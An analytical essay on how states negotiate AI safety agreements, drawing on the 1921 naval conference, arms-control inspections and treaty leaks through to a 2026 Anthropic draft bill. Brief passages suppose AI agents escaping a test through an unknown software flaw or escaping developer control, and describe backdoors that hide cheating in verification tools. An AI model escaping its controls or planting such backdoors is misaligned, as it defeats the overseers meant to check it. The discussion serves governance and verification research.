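Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1998 that an organisation can end up with deeper cooperation if it starts with the few states that want strict rules and admits others later, because the founders set the terms before the reluctant states have a vote. The EU grew in roughly this way, by requiring new members to accept its existing law. The Paris call has six founding governments and remains open to others, but its founders have less to offer newcomers than the EU had with its common market. They could make membership more attractive by sharing test results or accepting each other's evaluations, so that developers would not have to repeat the same test in every country.

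A weak text can also include a procedure for making it stricter. The Montreal Protocol required members to review its limits at least every four years from 1990, and it allowed a large enough majority to tighten existing limits for everyone without a new round of ratifications. None of the six AI declarations has a comparable procedure, so strengthening them means drafting a new text and seeking signatories again.

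## Hiding the bottom line and hiding capabilities

Governments negotiating over AI have reason to hide both the worst terms they would accept and their models' capabilities and weaknesses.

In the testing-days example, State A would accept as few as 20 days of testing and State B as many as 45. If B finds out A's limit, it can offer exactly 20 days, and A does no better by refusing. A's gain drops from the 12.5 days of an even split to nothing, while B's doubles to 25. Both states therefore have reason to claim stricter limits than they really have, but if both do, the talks may fail even though a deal was possible.

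A government gets a worse deal if its bottom line becomes known. Exposing a weakness in its models may do more harm, because a rival can exploit the weakness even if the talks collapse.

### The Washington Naval Conference

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build battleships at great expense. The US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference on the problem in Washington on 12 November 1921. His audience included all of Congress and some 400 journalists, according to Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020), and most people expected a formality.

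Hughes instead proposed that the three countries build no capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for at least ten years and scrap 66 that they already had or were planning. In his address, which the Senate published in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), he reminded the delegates that the peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 had produced only resolutions on armaments, and then named specific ships. The United States would give up fifteen that it was building, according to *Disarmament*, a press report of the time. Britain would drop four it had authorised but not begun, and Japan would lose the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that ordinary Japanese had helped to pay for. The Spectator (1921) reported that Britain would keep 22 capital ships, the United States 18 and Japan 10. Replacement tonnage would later be limited to 500,000 tons each for Britain and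 the United States and 300,000 for Japan.

Hughes had kept the plan secret until his speech. Arthur Balfour, the head of the British delegation, had to settle Britain's position while he sat waiting to reply, according to Ferris's *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932* (2015), a history of codebreaking. The speech revealed the American offer, but not the least the United States would accept.

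The plan allowed Japan six tons for every ten American tons, and Japan wanted seven. Under Hughes's ceilings, the difference was 50,000 tons, about one and a half ships of the maximum size he proposed, though HistoryNet puts it at three battleships. Naval officers on both sides thought the difference might decide whether Japan could fend off the American fleet in a war.

The Americans were reading Japan's telegrams through a small codebreaking bureau in New York, which Herbert Yardley ran and the State and War Departments secretly funded. The U.S. Department of Defense's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley* describes a telegram that Tokyo sent to its delegation on 28 November and that Yardley's staff decoded on 2 December. It told the delegates to avoid "any clash with Great Britain and America" and to try first for a ratio of 10:6.5. If pressed, they could accept 10:6 but should then seek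 limits on Pacific fortifications. Hughes kept pressing, and Japan agreed to 10:6 about a week after the telegram was decoded.

Japan got several things in return. The treaty of February 1922 barred the United States from adding fortifications in the Philippines and Guam, and Britain from doing so in Hong Kong. Without a strong base west of Hawaii, the American fleet would have had trouble fighting near Japan, so the lower ratio was safer for Japan than it looked. Japan also kept the *Mutsu* and scrapped an older ship instead, while the United States finished two more battleships and Britain built two new ones.

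### How much the decoded cables changed

The U.S. Army says the codebreakers put the United States in a very powerful negotiating position, and the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, says the country out-negotiated Japan thanks to their work. Both institutions have reason to be proud of Yardley, who worked for army intelligence and whose bureau was a forerunner of the NSA.

Ferris is more doubtful and thinks the 10:6 ratio might have emerged anyway, because Britain and the United States both demanded it and had strong bargaining positions. The *New York Times* had even guessed the point at which Japan would give way. The dates support him, since on 18 November, ten days before Tokyo sent the telegram, a press report from Washington, *Armaments*, described the Americans as strongly opposed to any change in the ratio.

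Yet Ferris also calls the decoded messages "fundamental" to what happened, since Hughes learned from them that he only had to wait. Without them, he might have compromised at 10:6.5, Tokyo's second choice. That would have given Japan another 25,000 tons, less than one large battleship. This is a guess, since Hughes never had to make that decision, but it gives some idea of the concession the codebreakers may have saved him.

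The United States was not the overall winner either, even though it knew Japan's limit on the ratio. Ferris notes that Japan scrapped far fewer ships than the other two and, as the weakest of the three, would have fallen much further behind in a building race. The United States gave up the most ships and then declined to build all the types the treaty still allowed.

A negotiator can also use a rival's secrets to find terms that suit everyone. At the London Naval Conference of 1930, Britain read every other delegation's telegrams, so its chief negotiator, Robert Craigie, knew roughly what Tokyo and Washington would each accept on heavy cruisers. He quietly suggested that the Americans keep their formal advantage but delay building three of their eighteen ships, which would leave Japan close to the 70 per cent ratio it wanted while the treaty lasted. Both governments accepted. But in 1930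 and 1931 the public learned about the codebreaking in Washington and the foreign pressure put on Tokyo in 1930. According to Ferris, this discredited the naval agreements in Japan and the liberal politicians who had made them.

Intercepted messages can reveal a government's bottom line only if it has decided on one. Yardley could read Tokyo's because the cabinet had put it in a telegram. If Trump has not decided how much mandatory testing he would accept, there is no bottom line for a Chinese codebreaker to discover.

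### Why states refuse inspectors

Governments that agree on terms still need a way to check that the other side keeps them. Inspectors need to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their own government in a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem is the main reason there are so few arms control agreements.

In their model, one state could build weapons and the other monitors it. A deal has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must make cheating likely enough to come to light that cheating doesn't pay. It also must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If *m* is the lowest level of monitoring that deters cheating and *s* is the highest level that is safe for the monitored state, a deal with inspections is possible only when

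*m* ≤ *s*

Suppose a government that secretly lets its companies skip a safety test gains 6 if nobody notices and loses 4 if inspectors catch it. If *q* is the chance of getting caught, the government expects no gain from cheating when 4*q* is at least 6(1 − *q*), so the minimum chance of detection, *m*, is 0.6. If any inspection with more than a 0.5 chance of catching cheating would also let a rival copy the model, *s* is 0.5, which is below *m*, and no deal is possible. A less revealing inspection method that raised *s* to 0.7 would make a deal possible at any *q* from 0.6 to 0.7.

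In Coe and Vaynman's model, states could always reach a deal if inspections revealed nothing except compliance. However tempting it was to cheat, they could keep adding inspectors until cheating was no longer worthwhile. Coe and Vaynman therefore think that fear of cheating can't by itself explain the lack of agreements. Their online appendix shows that the main results also hold when both states can arm.

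States don't need inspectors when their own spies and satellites can see enough. In 1921, states could monitor battleships without inspectors because the ships took years to build, usually in the open. Checking limits on aircraft and land forces would have required inspections, because a factory could switch from civilian aircraft to bombers and conscripts could quickly become soldiers. Britain refused inspections in the early 1930s because it had let its military stocks run down and feared that France would stop trusting its promise of protection if French inspectors saw how little was left.

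After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that handled his personal security. American officials took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, and that Saddam mainly feared that inspections would help the United States overthrow him, which it was trying to do.

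In negotiating the INF Treaty on medium-range missiles, signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on inspections that limited what each side had to reveal. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most secret factories. It later proposed inspecting a single production site with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the site was of a banned type, but not how other missiles worked.

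The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the trade-off does not necessarily explain that share of the spending. The naval case also fits the argument less well than Coe and Vaynman suggest. They accept that spies could miss small violations, but Ferris reports that Japan's heavy cruisers were about a third heavier than Japan admitted, and that Britain and the United States did not know. The excess totalled 35,000 tons.

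A good inspection method does not guarantee an agreement, and other scholars put more weight on politics. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal before discussing enforcement is useful. Vaynman's own later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), links arms control to uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, according to New Books Network.

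### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. For years the United States did not ratify it, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately from abroad. The strength of a seismic signal depends on the rock as well as the bomb. The officials preferred to lower a cable into a hole close to the explosion and measure how fast the shock wave crushed it, which shows how large the explosion was. But this meant that foreign scientists would have to work beside a nuclear weapon.

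In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its nuclear tests, in Nevada on 17 August and at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. They agreed beforehand on the equipment, its position and the data they would exchange. New verification rules for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty followed in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December. The rules let the host block signals that might show how the weapon worked, so visitors could measure the size of an explosion without learning the bomb's design.

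*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as technical cooperation that helped advance arms control despite intense rivalry. But the conditions were favourable, because relations were improving, both governments said they already respected the limit, and both could keep testing below it. The experiment made it easier to check a limit they had accepted, which is a smaller task than persuading them to accept one.

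### What cooperation on AI would reveal

Large data centres are the closest thing in AI to the battleships of 1921. They take a long time to build and satellites can see them, so governments could check a limit on their size largely by themselves. It is much harder to see what a data centre is being used for, because the same chips can run a medical assistant or a tool for breaking into computers. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how arms control is complicated when one technology has both civilian and military uses. The problem is worst when outsiders can't easily tell the uses apart and the technology is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Both are increasingly true of AI.

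Even an outside evaluator who can only send questions to a model learns which dangerous tasks it can perform and how its safeguards fail. A rival could use a list of those failures to attack any hospital or bank that uses the model. The results also show how far ahead or behind the model's maker is. A government may refuse an evaluation to hide that its models are worse than others believe, much as Britain refused to show its empty stores.

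A useful incident notification has to include some detail about what went wrong. If AI agents escape from a test through a previously unknown software flaw, a warning that allows another country to fix the flaw also allows it to exploit the flaw against anyone who has not fixed it yet. The warning may also reveal how capable the agents were and how long their developer took to notice. The US–China incident channel has no published rule on what a warning must contain. One option would be to report which systems the agents reached, when they reached them, and how defenders can recognise the attack, but leave out how the model works.

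Sharing test methods can give away a lot. Testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model to find out how much harm it could do. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the techniques testers use may also improve ordinary models. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons also shows what its designers consider dangerous, and it gives anyone who wants such a model a score to aim for. Tests for false or biased answers are much less sensitive.

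The Iraqi case shows the risk of inferring too much from a refusal. China would have reason to object to letting outsiders near its model weights even if it intended to comply with an agreement, as would the United States. Its objection therefore does not show that it is hiding a dangerous model or planning to break the agreement.

### Where rivals could work together

Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of possible joint work on AI safety for four risks. The work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give someone an opening to do deliberate harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

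| Area | Example | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors may see a data centre's security; a partner may plant a backdoor that hides cheating |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States may push standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers or software for safety research | Partners may use it to build more capable models, or tamper with it |
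| Evaluations | Joint tests of a model's hacking ability | Techniques may improve a rival's models; tests may reveal national security secrets |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification methods and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols mostly contain what everyone already knows, so they reveal little. Verification research can focus on confirming claims a developer has already made, which reveals less than searching a model for unknown abilities. To guard against backdoors, they suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people who find flaws. They do not advise rivals to avoid the other two areas, and they regard general-purpose testing software as fairly safe to share.

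The ranking is based on the researchers' judgement rather than measurements, and they did not compare the benefits of working in each area. The ranking also concerns joint research on verification, which is much easier to accept than verification itself. Even if Chinese and American engineers designed an inspection system together, both governments could still refuse to install it.

By this ranking, Washington and Beijing have made a sensible start with incident notification. The exchange on testing that Bessent expected is riskier, but it would be safer if it covered when to test and how to report results, and left out techniques for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities.

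### Verification that reveals less

Researchers are trying to build tools for AI that, like the missile sensor used under the INF Treaty, confirm one fact and hide the rest. One simple tool is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing the file changes the code, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it. If a developer recorded the hash of a model's weights when testing began, an inspector could later compare it with the hash of the model on sale to check that the developer had not swapped in an untested model. The inspector would never see the weights, but would need to trust the machine that calculated the hash.

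Checking how a developer trained a model takes more work. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips record hashes of a model at intervals during training. An inspector could then pick parts of the run at random and have a trusted computer repeat them to see whether the results match. If 5 per cent of the record is false, 18 random checks have about a 60 per cent chance of finding at least one false part (1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.6), which would be just enough to deter the cheating government in the earlier example. Fifty checks would raise the chance to 92 per cent.

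Such a system can't find a training run that a developer never declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, therefore proposes six overlapping layers of checks for large-scale AI. These include security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and human sources such as whistleblowers, so a cheater would have to defeat several layers at once. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify compliance this way while keeping their secrets, but many of the technologies have yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

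A neutral body could also carry out the inspections and report only whether a state had complied. Coe and Vaynman write that this removes the trade-off in principle. But both states must trust the body to report cheating and to keep everything else to itself. The United Nations inspectors in Iraq were supposed to be neutral, but the CIA reportedly used them to gather intelligence on Saddam's government.

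## When drafts leak to the public

When American codebreakers read Japan's telegrams in 1921, Hughes learned Tokyo's limit without Tokyo knowing. A leaked draft gives the same kind of information to everyone at once, including legislators, companies and campaigners who can still try to change the deal. Most governments therefore negotiate in private and try to keep the papers secret, though secrecy also has drawbacks.

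### What closed doors allow

Negotiators often make offers that depend on getting something back. In the testing-days example, A might come down from 40 days to 30 if B promised to report serious accidents. If a newspaper reported only the 30 days, A's voters would see a concession with nothing in return, and B could treat 30 as A's new opening position. The United States reportedly had a similar worry when it asked for closed drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention.

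The political scientist David Stasavage gave another reason for secrecy in *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (2004). In his model, voters don't know whether their negotiator shares their aims. If they can watch the talks, the negotiator has a reason to take a tough stand to prove loyalty, even when a softer one would get the voters a better result. Secrecy weakens that incentive, but it also makes it harder for voters to tell whether a poor deal came from a stubborn opponent or a disloyal negotiator.

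As an invented example, suppose A's voters gain 1 for every day of testing above 20, and nobody in A knows B's limit, which is 40 days with a 30 per cent chance and 30 days otherwise. Demanding 40 days is worth 0.3 × 20 = 6 to the voters on average, because B usually refuses. Demanding 30 is worth 10 for certain. In private, a loyal negotiator asks for 30. In public, 30 looks like the demand of someone who sides with the AI companies, so a loyal negotiator who values the voters' trust at more than 4 asks for 40 instead. A negotiator who does side with the companies may also ask for 40, to avoid suspicion. The talks then fail 70 per cent of the time, and the voters still don't know whether their negotiator is loyal.

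In closed talks, though, a negotiator who sides with the companies could settle for 22 days and blame B, leaving voters a gain of only 2. If *L* is the chance that the negotiator is loyal to the voters, closed talks are worth 10*L* + 2(1 − *L*) to them. This exceeds 6, the value of open talks, only when *L* is above 1/2. On these figures, voters who think their government probably sides with the companies are right to demand open talks, even though open talks usually fail.

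Other theorists also expect tougher bargaining in public but disagree about why. *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* argues that negotiators who cannot judge what the other side wants make aggressive demands in public to look as if they can. In *Open- versus closed-door negotiations*, voters who watch the talks can end them after the other side rejects an offer. This makes the other side less willing to reject offers, so the negotiator can ask for more. These tougher demands come from real leverage and may benefit the voters. The claim that public talks are tougher is therefore better supported than the claim that they are worse.

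Closed talks can also hurt countries that aren't taking part. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, a study of disputes at the World Trade Organization, accepts that governments settle more easily in private but argues that they can then make deals at others' expense. The United States and China could do the same with AI, for instance by deciding between themselves which countries may buy advanced models.

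Secrecy only helps negotiators if they expect it to last. Fehrler and Hahn model committees whose members may leak information to outsiders. They predict that such a committee approves projects as often as a formally open one, and that people are equally well off under either. If the same holds between states, a government whose officials leak constantly gets few of the benefits of secrecy. Other governments may also avoid secret talks with it. After a newspaper published the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in June 1971, Henry Kissinger warned President Nixon that foreign powers "will not agree to secret negotiations" with a country that can't control its leaks, according to the Nixon Foundation.

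### Who leaks and what they want

Trade negotiators meet often enough for researchers to compare leaks across many talks. In *The Causes and Effects of Leaks in International Negotiations*, Castle and Pelc (2019) collected 120 leaks from 2006 to 2015, the first dataset of its kind. They asked whether the leaks were "offensive", meant to push governments into more ambitious commitments, or "defensive", meant to reduce those commitments.

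Most of the leaks appear to have been defensive. They clustered around new kinds of legal provision, and most seem to have come from the EU. Castle and Pelc also used party manifestos to track opinion within the EU, and found more leaks when the average party was more opposed to economic liberalisation. This is a correlation, and an unusually controversial negotiation could have increased both the opposition and the leaks. The dataset also can't include drafts that officials quietly pass to companies, because nobody else hears about them.

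The finding about new provisions matters for AI because almost every provision is new. It also suggests that people who think an AI draft goes too far are the most likely to leak it. A trade agreement mostly removes barriers, whereas an AI safety agreement would add obligations, so the same defensive motive could lead a company's ally in government to leak the draft.

Castle and Pelc found that CETA, the trade agreement between Canada and the EU, got more negative coverage when its text leaked than when the governments released the same text. In August 2014 a German news programme published 521 pages of the agreement, as Brewster reported in *CETA text leaked by German media stokes trade deal's critics*. Canada and the EU had finished negotiating the week before and refused to release the text. They published it in September.

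The wording was identical, so the difference can't come from the agreement's content, but it may come partly from timing. In August the text was news and neither government had its explanations ready. By September journalists had already covered the most controversial parts.

The secrecy meant to keep the agreement from the public had also kept the full text from Canada's industry department, which was responsible for part of it. Michael Geist (2016), a Canadian law professor, published internal messages in which the department asked whether it could have a full copy now that the text had leaked.

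People leak for several purposes, which the testing-days example can illustrate.

| Purpose | What an official in A might leak | Hoped-for result |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilising opponents | A draft in which A accepts only 25 days | Campaigners protest before A signs |
| Tying one's own government's hands | A's instructions to accept no fewer than 40 days | A's ministers can't quietly retreat |
| Exposing the other side | B's request to exempt its largest company | B's voters and allies object |
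| Testing a reaction | A plan for 30 days that no minister has endorsed | Ministers adopt the plan or disown it |

Ministers often approve of some kinds of leak. *Leaks* (Aftergood, 2013) summarises a study by the law professor David Pozen, who argues that governments condemn leaks in public but tolerate many of them because leaks let officials send messages, manage public perceptions and vent frustration. Outsiders usually have to guess a leaker's purpose from who benefits, which is unreliable because a leak can help people who had nothing to do with it.

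Timing also limits a leak's effect. The draft of the 2025 Paris summit statement leaked too close to the summit for safety researchers' complaints to change it.

### SALT I, 1971

The Nixon White House hid its most important arms talks from much of its own government. The United States and the Soviet Union had been holding talks, called SALT, on strategic nuclear weapons since November 1969. Moscow wanted to limit anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences first, but Washington wanted to limit offensive missiles as well. Leaks had already made the main disagreements public.

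Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control* describes how Nixon and Kissinger used a private channel to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, to get past the deadlock and bypass their own officials. On 9 January 1971 Kissinger told Dobrynin that the United States would accept an ABM agreement if the Soviet Union stopped starting new land-based missiles while talks on offensive weapons continued. The secretaries of state and defence didn't know about the channel, and neither did Gerard Smith, who was leading the official American delegation.

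The channel produced a framework that the two governments announced on 20 May, but it nearly failed two weeks earlier. Smith's Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, talked to him for five hours on a boat trip and described terms close to the ones Kissinger had offered in private. Smith took them for a new Soviet proposal and wanted to reply. On 11 May, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Kissinger complained to Dobrynin that he couldn't correct Smith because "no one knows I have talked with you". Dobrynin insisted that Semenov had no authority to propose anything. In the official record, the State Department finds frequent miscommunication between Smith and Kissinger.

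On 23 July, William Beecher described the American proposals on the front page of the *New York Times*. In a memo titled *Press Allegations re Use of Agency Polygraph*, the CIA's head of security called the article "devastatingly accurate" and said it quoted a presidential memorandum that Smith had received a few days before (Osborn, 1973).

Nixon was furious about the leak. The Nixon Presidential Library's *July 24, 1971 Conversation Between Nixon, Krogh and Ehrlichman* shows that he worried it would jeopardise the American negotiating position and wanted hundreds of officials to agree to lie-detector tests. He admitted that he didn't know how accurate the tests were but expected them to frighten people. His aide John Ehrlichman named a prime suspect at the Pentagon, partly because the man's views resembled those in the article. Osborn reports that the tests cleared the suspect and three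 others. According to Time's *More Evidence*, Nixon thought this leak affected national security in a way that the Pentagon Papers had not.

Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative columnist, later objected that Beecher had revealed no weapon designs and had only told Americans what their diplomats were offering Moscow. She was campaigning against the next round of talks, but her argument is reasonable for any proposal the Soviet side had already received. It is weaker for an internal memorandum, which can include concessions that negotiators are holding back.

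The leak didn't prevent a deal. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive weapons in May 1972, and the Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2. Kissinger and Dobrynin had settled the framework before Beecher's article appeared, so the leak could do less damage. The United States might have got slightly better terms without the leak, but we can't tell from the result alone.

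The search for leakers did more visible damage. Egil Krogh, who ran it, also helped lead the White House unit that broke into the office of Daniel Ellsberg's psychiatrist that September, looking for material on Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers.

### ACTA, 2008–12

The dates don't fit well with the claim that a leak killed the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), though it is the usual example of a leak killing a treaty. The United States, the EU, Japan and eight other governments negotiated it between 2008 and 2010. Early in 2010, a draft of the internet chapter leaked, with a footnote suggesting that internet providers could have a policy of cutting off customers who repeatedly infringed copyright. A fuller draft came out in March and showed which government wanted which wording.

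The European Parliament voted by 633 to 13 that month to demand more openness, and in April the negotiators published an official draft without the governments' names. The final version, completed later that year, omitted the footnote. The leaks probably helped get the text published. They may also have helped remove the footnote, although the EU was already reluctant to go beyond its own law.

Parliament rejected ACTA in July 2012, well over a year after the final text became public, so the leaks were no longer revealing anything. The street protests began in Poland in January 2012, just after Wikipedia and other websites had gone dark to protest against two American copyright bills. The websites' protest had made millions of people aware of online copyright enforcement. The Lisbon Treaty had also given Parliament a veto over trade agreements in December 2009, after the ACTA talks had begun.

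The secrecy of the ACTA negotiations continued to hurt the agreement even after that secrecy ended. Kader Arif, who was guiding ACTA through the European Parliament, resigned from that role in January 2012 and complained about the lack of openness in the talks. Critics could keep quoting the leaked footnote as evidence of what the negotiators had wanted. By the time a government publishes a final text, many people may have already decided not to trust it.

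### The TTIP papers, 2016

The European Commission tried to avoid a repeat of ACTA in its talks with the United States on the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), which began in 2013. EU governments published their negotiating instructions in October 2014, and from January 2015 the Commission published its own proposed legal texts. FFII, a campaign group, says the documents EU institutions released had often already leaked. The United States published fact sheets instead of its proposals, so the combined drafts, which showed both sides' wording, stayed secret.

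On 2 May 2016 Greenpeace Netherlands published 248 pages of the combined drafts of the proposed EU-US trade agreement. Since the EU's proposals were already largely public, the leak mainly revealed the American ones. Common Dreams (2016) reported that these proposals would have given American firms the same say over planned EU rules as European firms. Guy Taylor of the campaign group Global Justice Now called the agreement a "corporate power grab". The EU's trade commissioner, Cecilia Malmström, replied that the drafts showed what each side had asked for and that the EU had not agreed to the American requests.

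Her answer was easier to believe because readers could compare the leaked drafts with what the Commission had published. But the EU's openness didn't win over TTIP's opponents. A petition against TTIP and CETA had collected more than three million signatures by October 2015, months after the Commission began publishing its proposals.

The day after the leak, President François Hollande said that France would reject TTIP at that stage. But his trade minister had threatened to end the talks the previous September, so the leak probably affected the timing of Hollande's statement more than his position. Taylor himself said the talks had been "on increasingly shaky ground", and described the leak as another nail in the coffin. The talks stopped after Donald Trump won the presidential election that November. The leak can't explain that, and many European governments were already losing interest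 in a deal before their own elections.

A negotiator can publish its own proposals without the other side's permission. Doing so leaves less for a leak to reveal and lets voters check whether the negotiator is asking for what they want, but it also makes later concessions easier to see. In AI talks, the EU would lose less by publishing than the United States or China would, since its main demands are already in a published law.

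### The French, German and Italian paper, November 2023

In autumn 2023, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament were close to agreeing on binding duties for the most powerful foundation models, the large AI models that other products are built on. A meeting on 10 November broke down after France, Germany and Italy objected. About a week later, Reuters and the news site Euractiv reported on a joint paper in which the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation". Developers would follow codes of conduct and publish basic information about their models, but would face no penalties at first. The governments argued that the risks came from how people used AI, not from the models themselves.

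The paper turned a general worry about overregulation, which all three governments had voiced in public, into a specific alternative to the rules under negotiation. It also showed that the EU's three largest countries were acting together. They have about 47 per cent of the EU's population, so they needed only one more government to block the Act. The three governments did not want to deny the paper's contents, and the German digital minister, Volker Wissing, defended its approach in comments to Reuters.

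Members of Parliament refused to let developers of foundation models regulate themselves, and AI researchers wrote open letters against the proposal. Critics also suspected that France and Germany were protecting two young companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. A former French digital minister, Cédric O, was advising Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, answered that the law should regulate products, not the general-purpose technology they are built on.

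The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. The three governments secured a role for codes of practice, but not as a replacement for legal duties for general-purpose models. All the member states approved the text in February 2024.

The leak probably didn't change much of this. The three governments had already blocked progress at the 10 November meeting, and they wrote their paper to persuade the other governments, so its content would have reached the negotiators anyway. The publicity mainly drew in people outside the negotiations, most of whom wanted stricter rules. It may have made a complete exemption for foundation models harder to defend, but Parliament had opposed one before the leak.

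The paper's critics thought less of it when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft a few weeks after the governments approved the Act. Some members of Parliament asked whether the argument for protecting a European company had also benefited an American one.

### Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026

Companies can also circulate drafts privately. On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a frontier AI bill it had written. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

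Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would bar every other agency from stopping a model's development, release or internal use.

Other parts of the draft would apply whether or not a model came near the threshold. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* lists safety frameworks, public reports on new models, whistleblower protections and a duty to report serious incidents. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess the companies periodically. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The companies could pay the evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result.

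The figures of 50 people and $1 billion resemble those in California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported. SB 53 uses them to define the catastrophic risks that developers must plan for and report on, but it doesn't let the state block models. In Anthropic's draft, the figures limit a power to block models, and the word "imminent" narrows that power further. A regulator can ask a company to plan for a danger that might arise in two years, but would struggle to convince a judge that the danger was imminent.

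The draft also made Anthropic's position on state laws clearer. It would have federal law override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In September 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, the company said federal rules would be best but AI development wouldn't pause until Washington acted. In June 2026 it wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". Its head of state and local government relations had also hoped states would keep passing stricter laws.

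The draft is consistent with the June statement if the federal law counts as strong. It is harder to reconcile with the hope that state laws would keep getting stricter, because it would stop states from tightening their rules on some of the most important matters. Legislators who had heard only the public statements could reasonably have expected a bill that set a minimum.

Anthropic had its own reason to want a judge involved. The June order against two of its models kept them offline until 1 July, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Anthropic's bill would make it much harder for officials to do that again. The company may sincerely believe that a court would make better decisions than officials on the telephone, but it would also gain commercially.

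The harshest criticism came from the left. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) complained that the government couldn't regulate a model that might kill only a few people, and that the bill ignored other harms such as fraud. The first complaint goes too far, because the duties to test and report would apply regardless of the threshold, but it is right about the power to block a model. None of that summer's accidents had killed large numbers of people or caused a billion dollars of damage, so officials would have had to persuade a judge that something much worse was about to happen.

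Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other leading developers had gone. He still considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the House bill by Obernolte and Trahan. That comparison is more useful than asking whether 50 casualties is a lot, because Congress will have to choose between bills, including another drafted by Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz.

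Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the draft and said the bill followed a framework it had published in June, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. This limited the embarrassment but turned a private suggestion into a public position. Competitors can now call it a retreat if Anthropic accepts a lower threshold, and safety campaigners will notice if it asks for a higher one.

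It is unclear who leaked the draft or why. Opponents of overriding state laws had a reason to leak it, as did anyone who wanted to see how people would react before Congress returned from the election. What happened next in Congress is also hard to attribute to the leak. Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act took the opposite approach to state laws from the draft, but her party, the Democrats, had just won both houses and had opposed overriding those laws long before October.

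Foreign governments can also learn from the draft that at least one leading American developer, Anthropic, would accept compulsory testing and outside evaluation under American law. The draft doesn't show the most that Anthropic would accept, because a company that writes its own bill expects legislators to ask for more.

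## Companies as negotiating parties

AI companies can't sign treaties or vote in legislatures, but governments need their help to write testing standards and usually to enforce them. Anthropic, for example, could give Congress a fully drafted bill because it understands frontier models better than most of the officials who would regulate them.

### What companies have and what they want

Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them or a law compels access. Developers also know best which tests are informative. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the US government's release standards in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

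A company can also withhold a product. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2023 that the company would leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. Meta went further in July 2024, when it kept a new model that handles images out of Europe and blamed unclear rules. A company that withdraws loses sales and sends customers to its rivals, so the threat to withdraw is most believable when no rival has a close substitute.

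Governments also want the investment AI companies bring, and the US government relies on these companies to compete with China. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2026 Trump refused to sign an order on testing because he didn't want "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". OpenAI reportedly suggested giving the US government a 5 per cent stake in the company, according to The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026). A government that owned shares would lose money whenever its safety rules delayed a profitable product.

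A determined government still has more power than any of these companies. The US government kept two Anthropic models offline for over two weeks in June, and OpenAI delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request. Companies have the most influence while officials are still deciding what to do.

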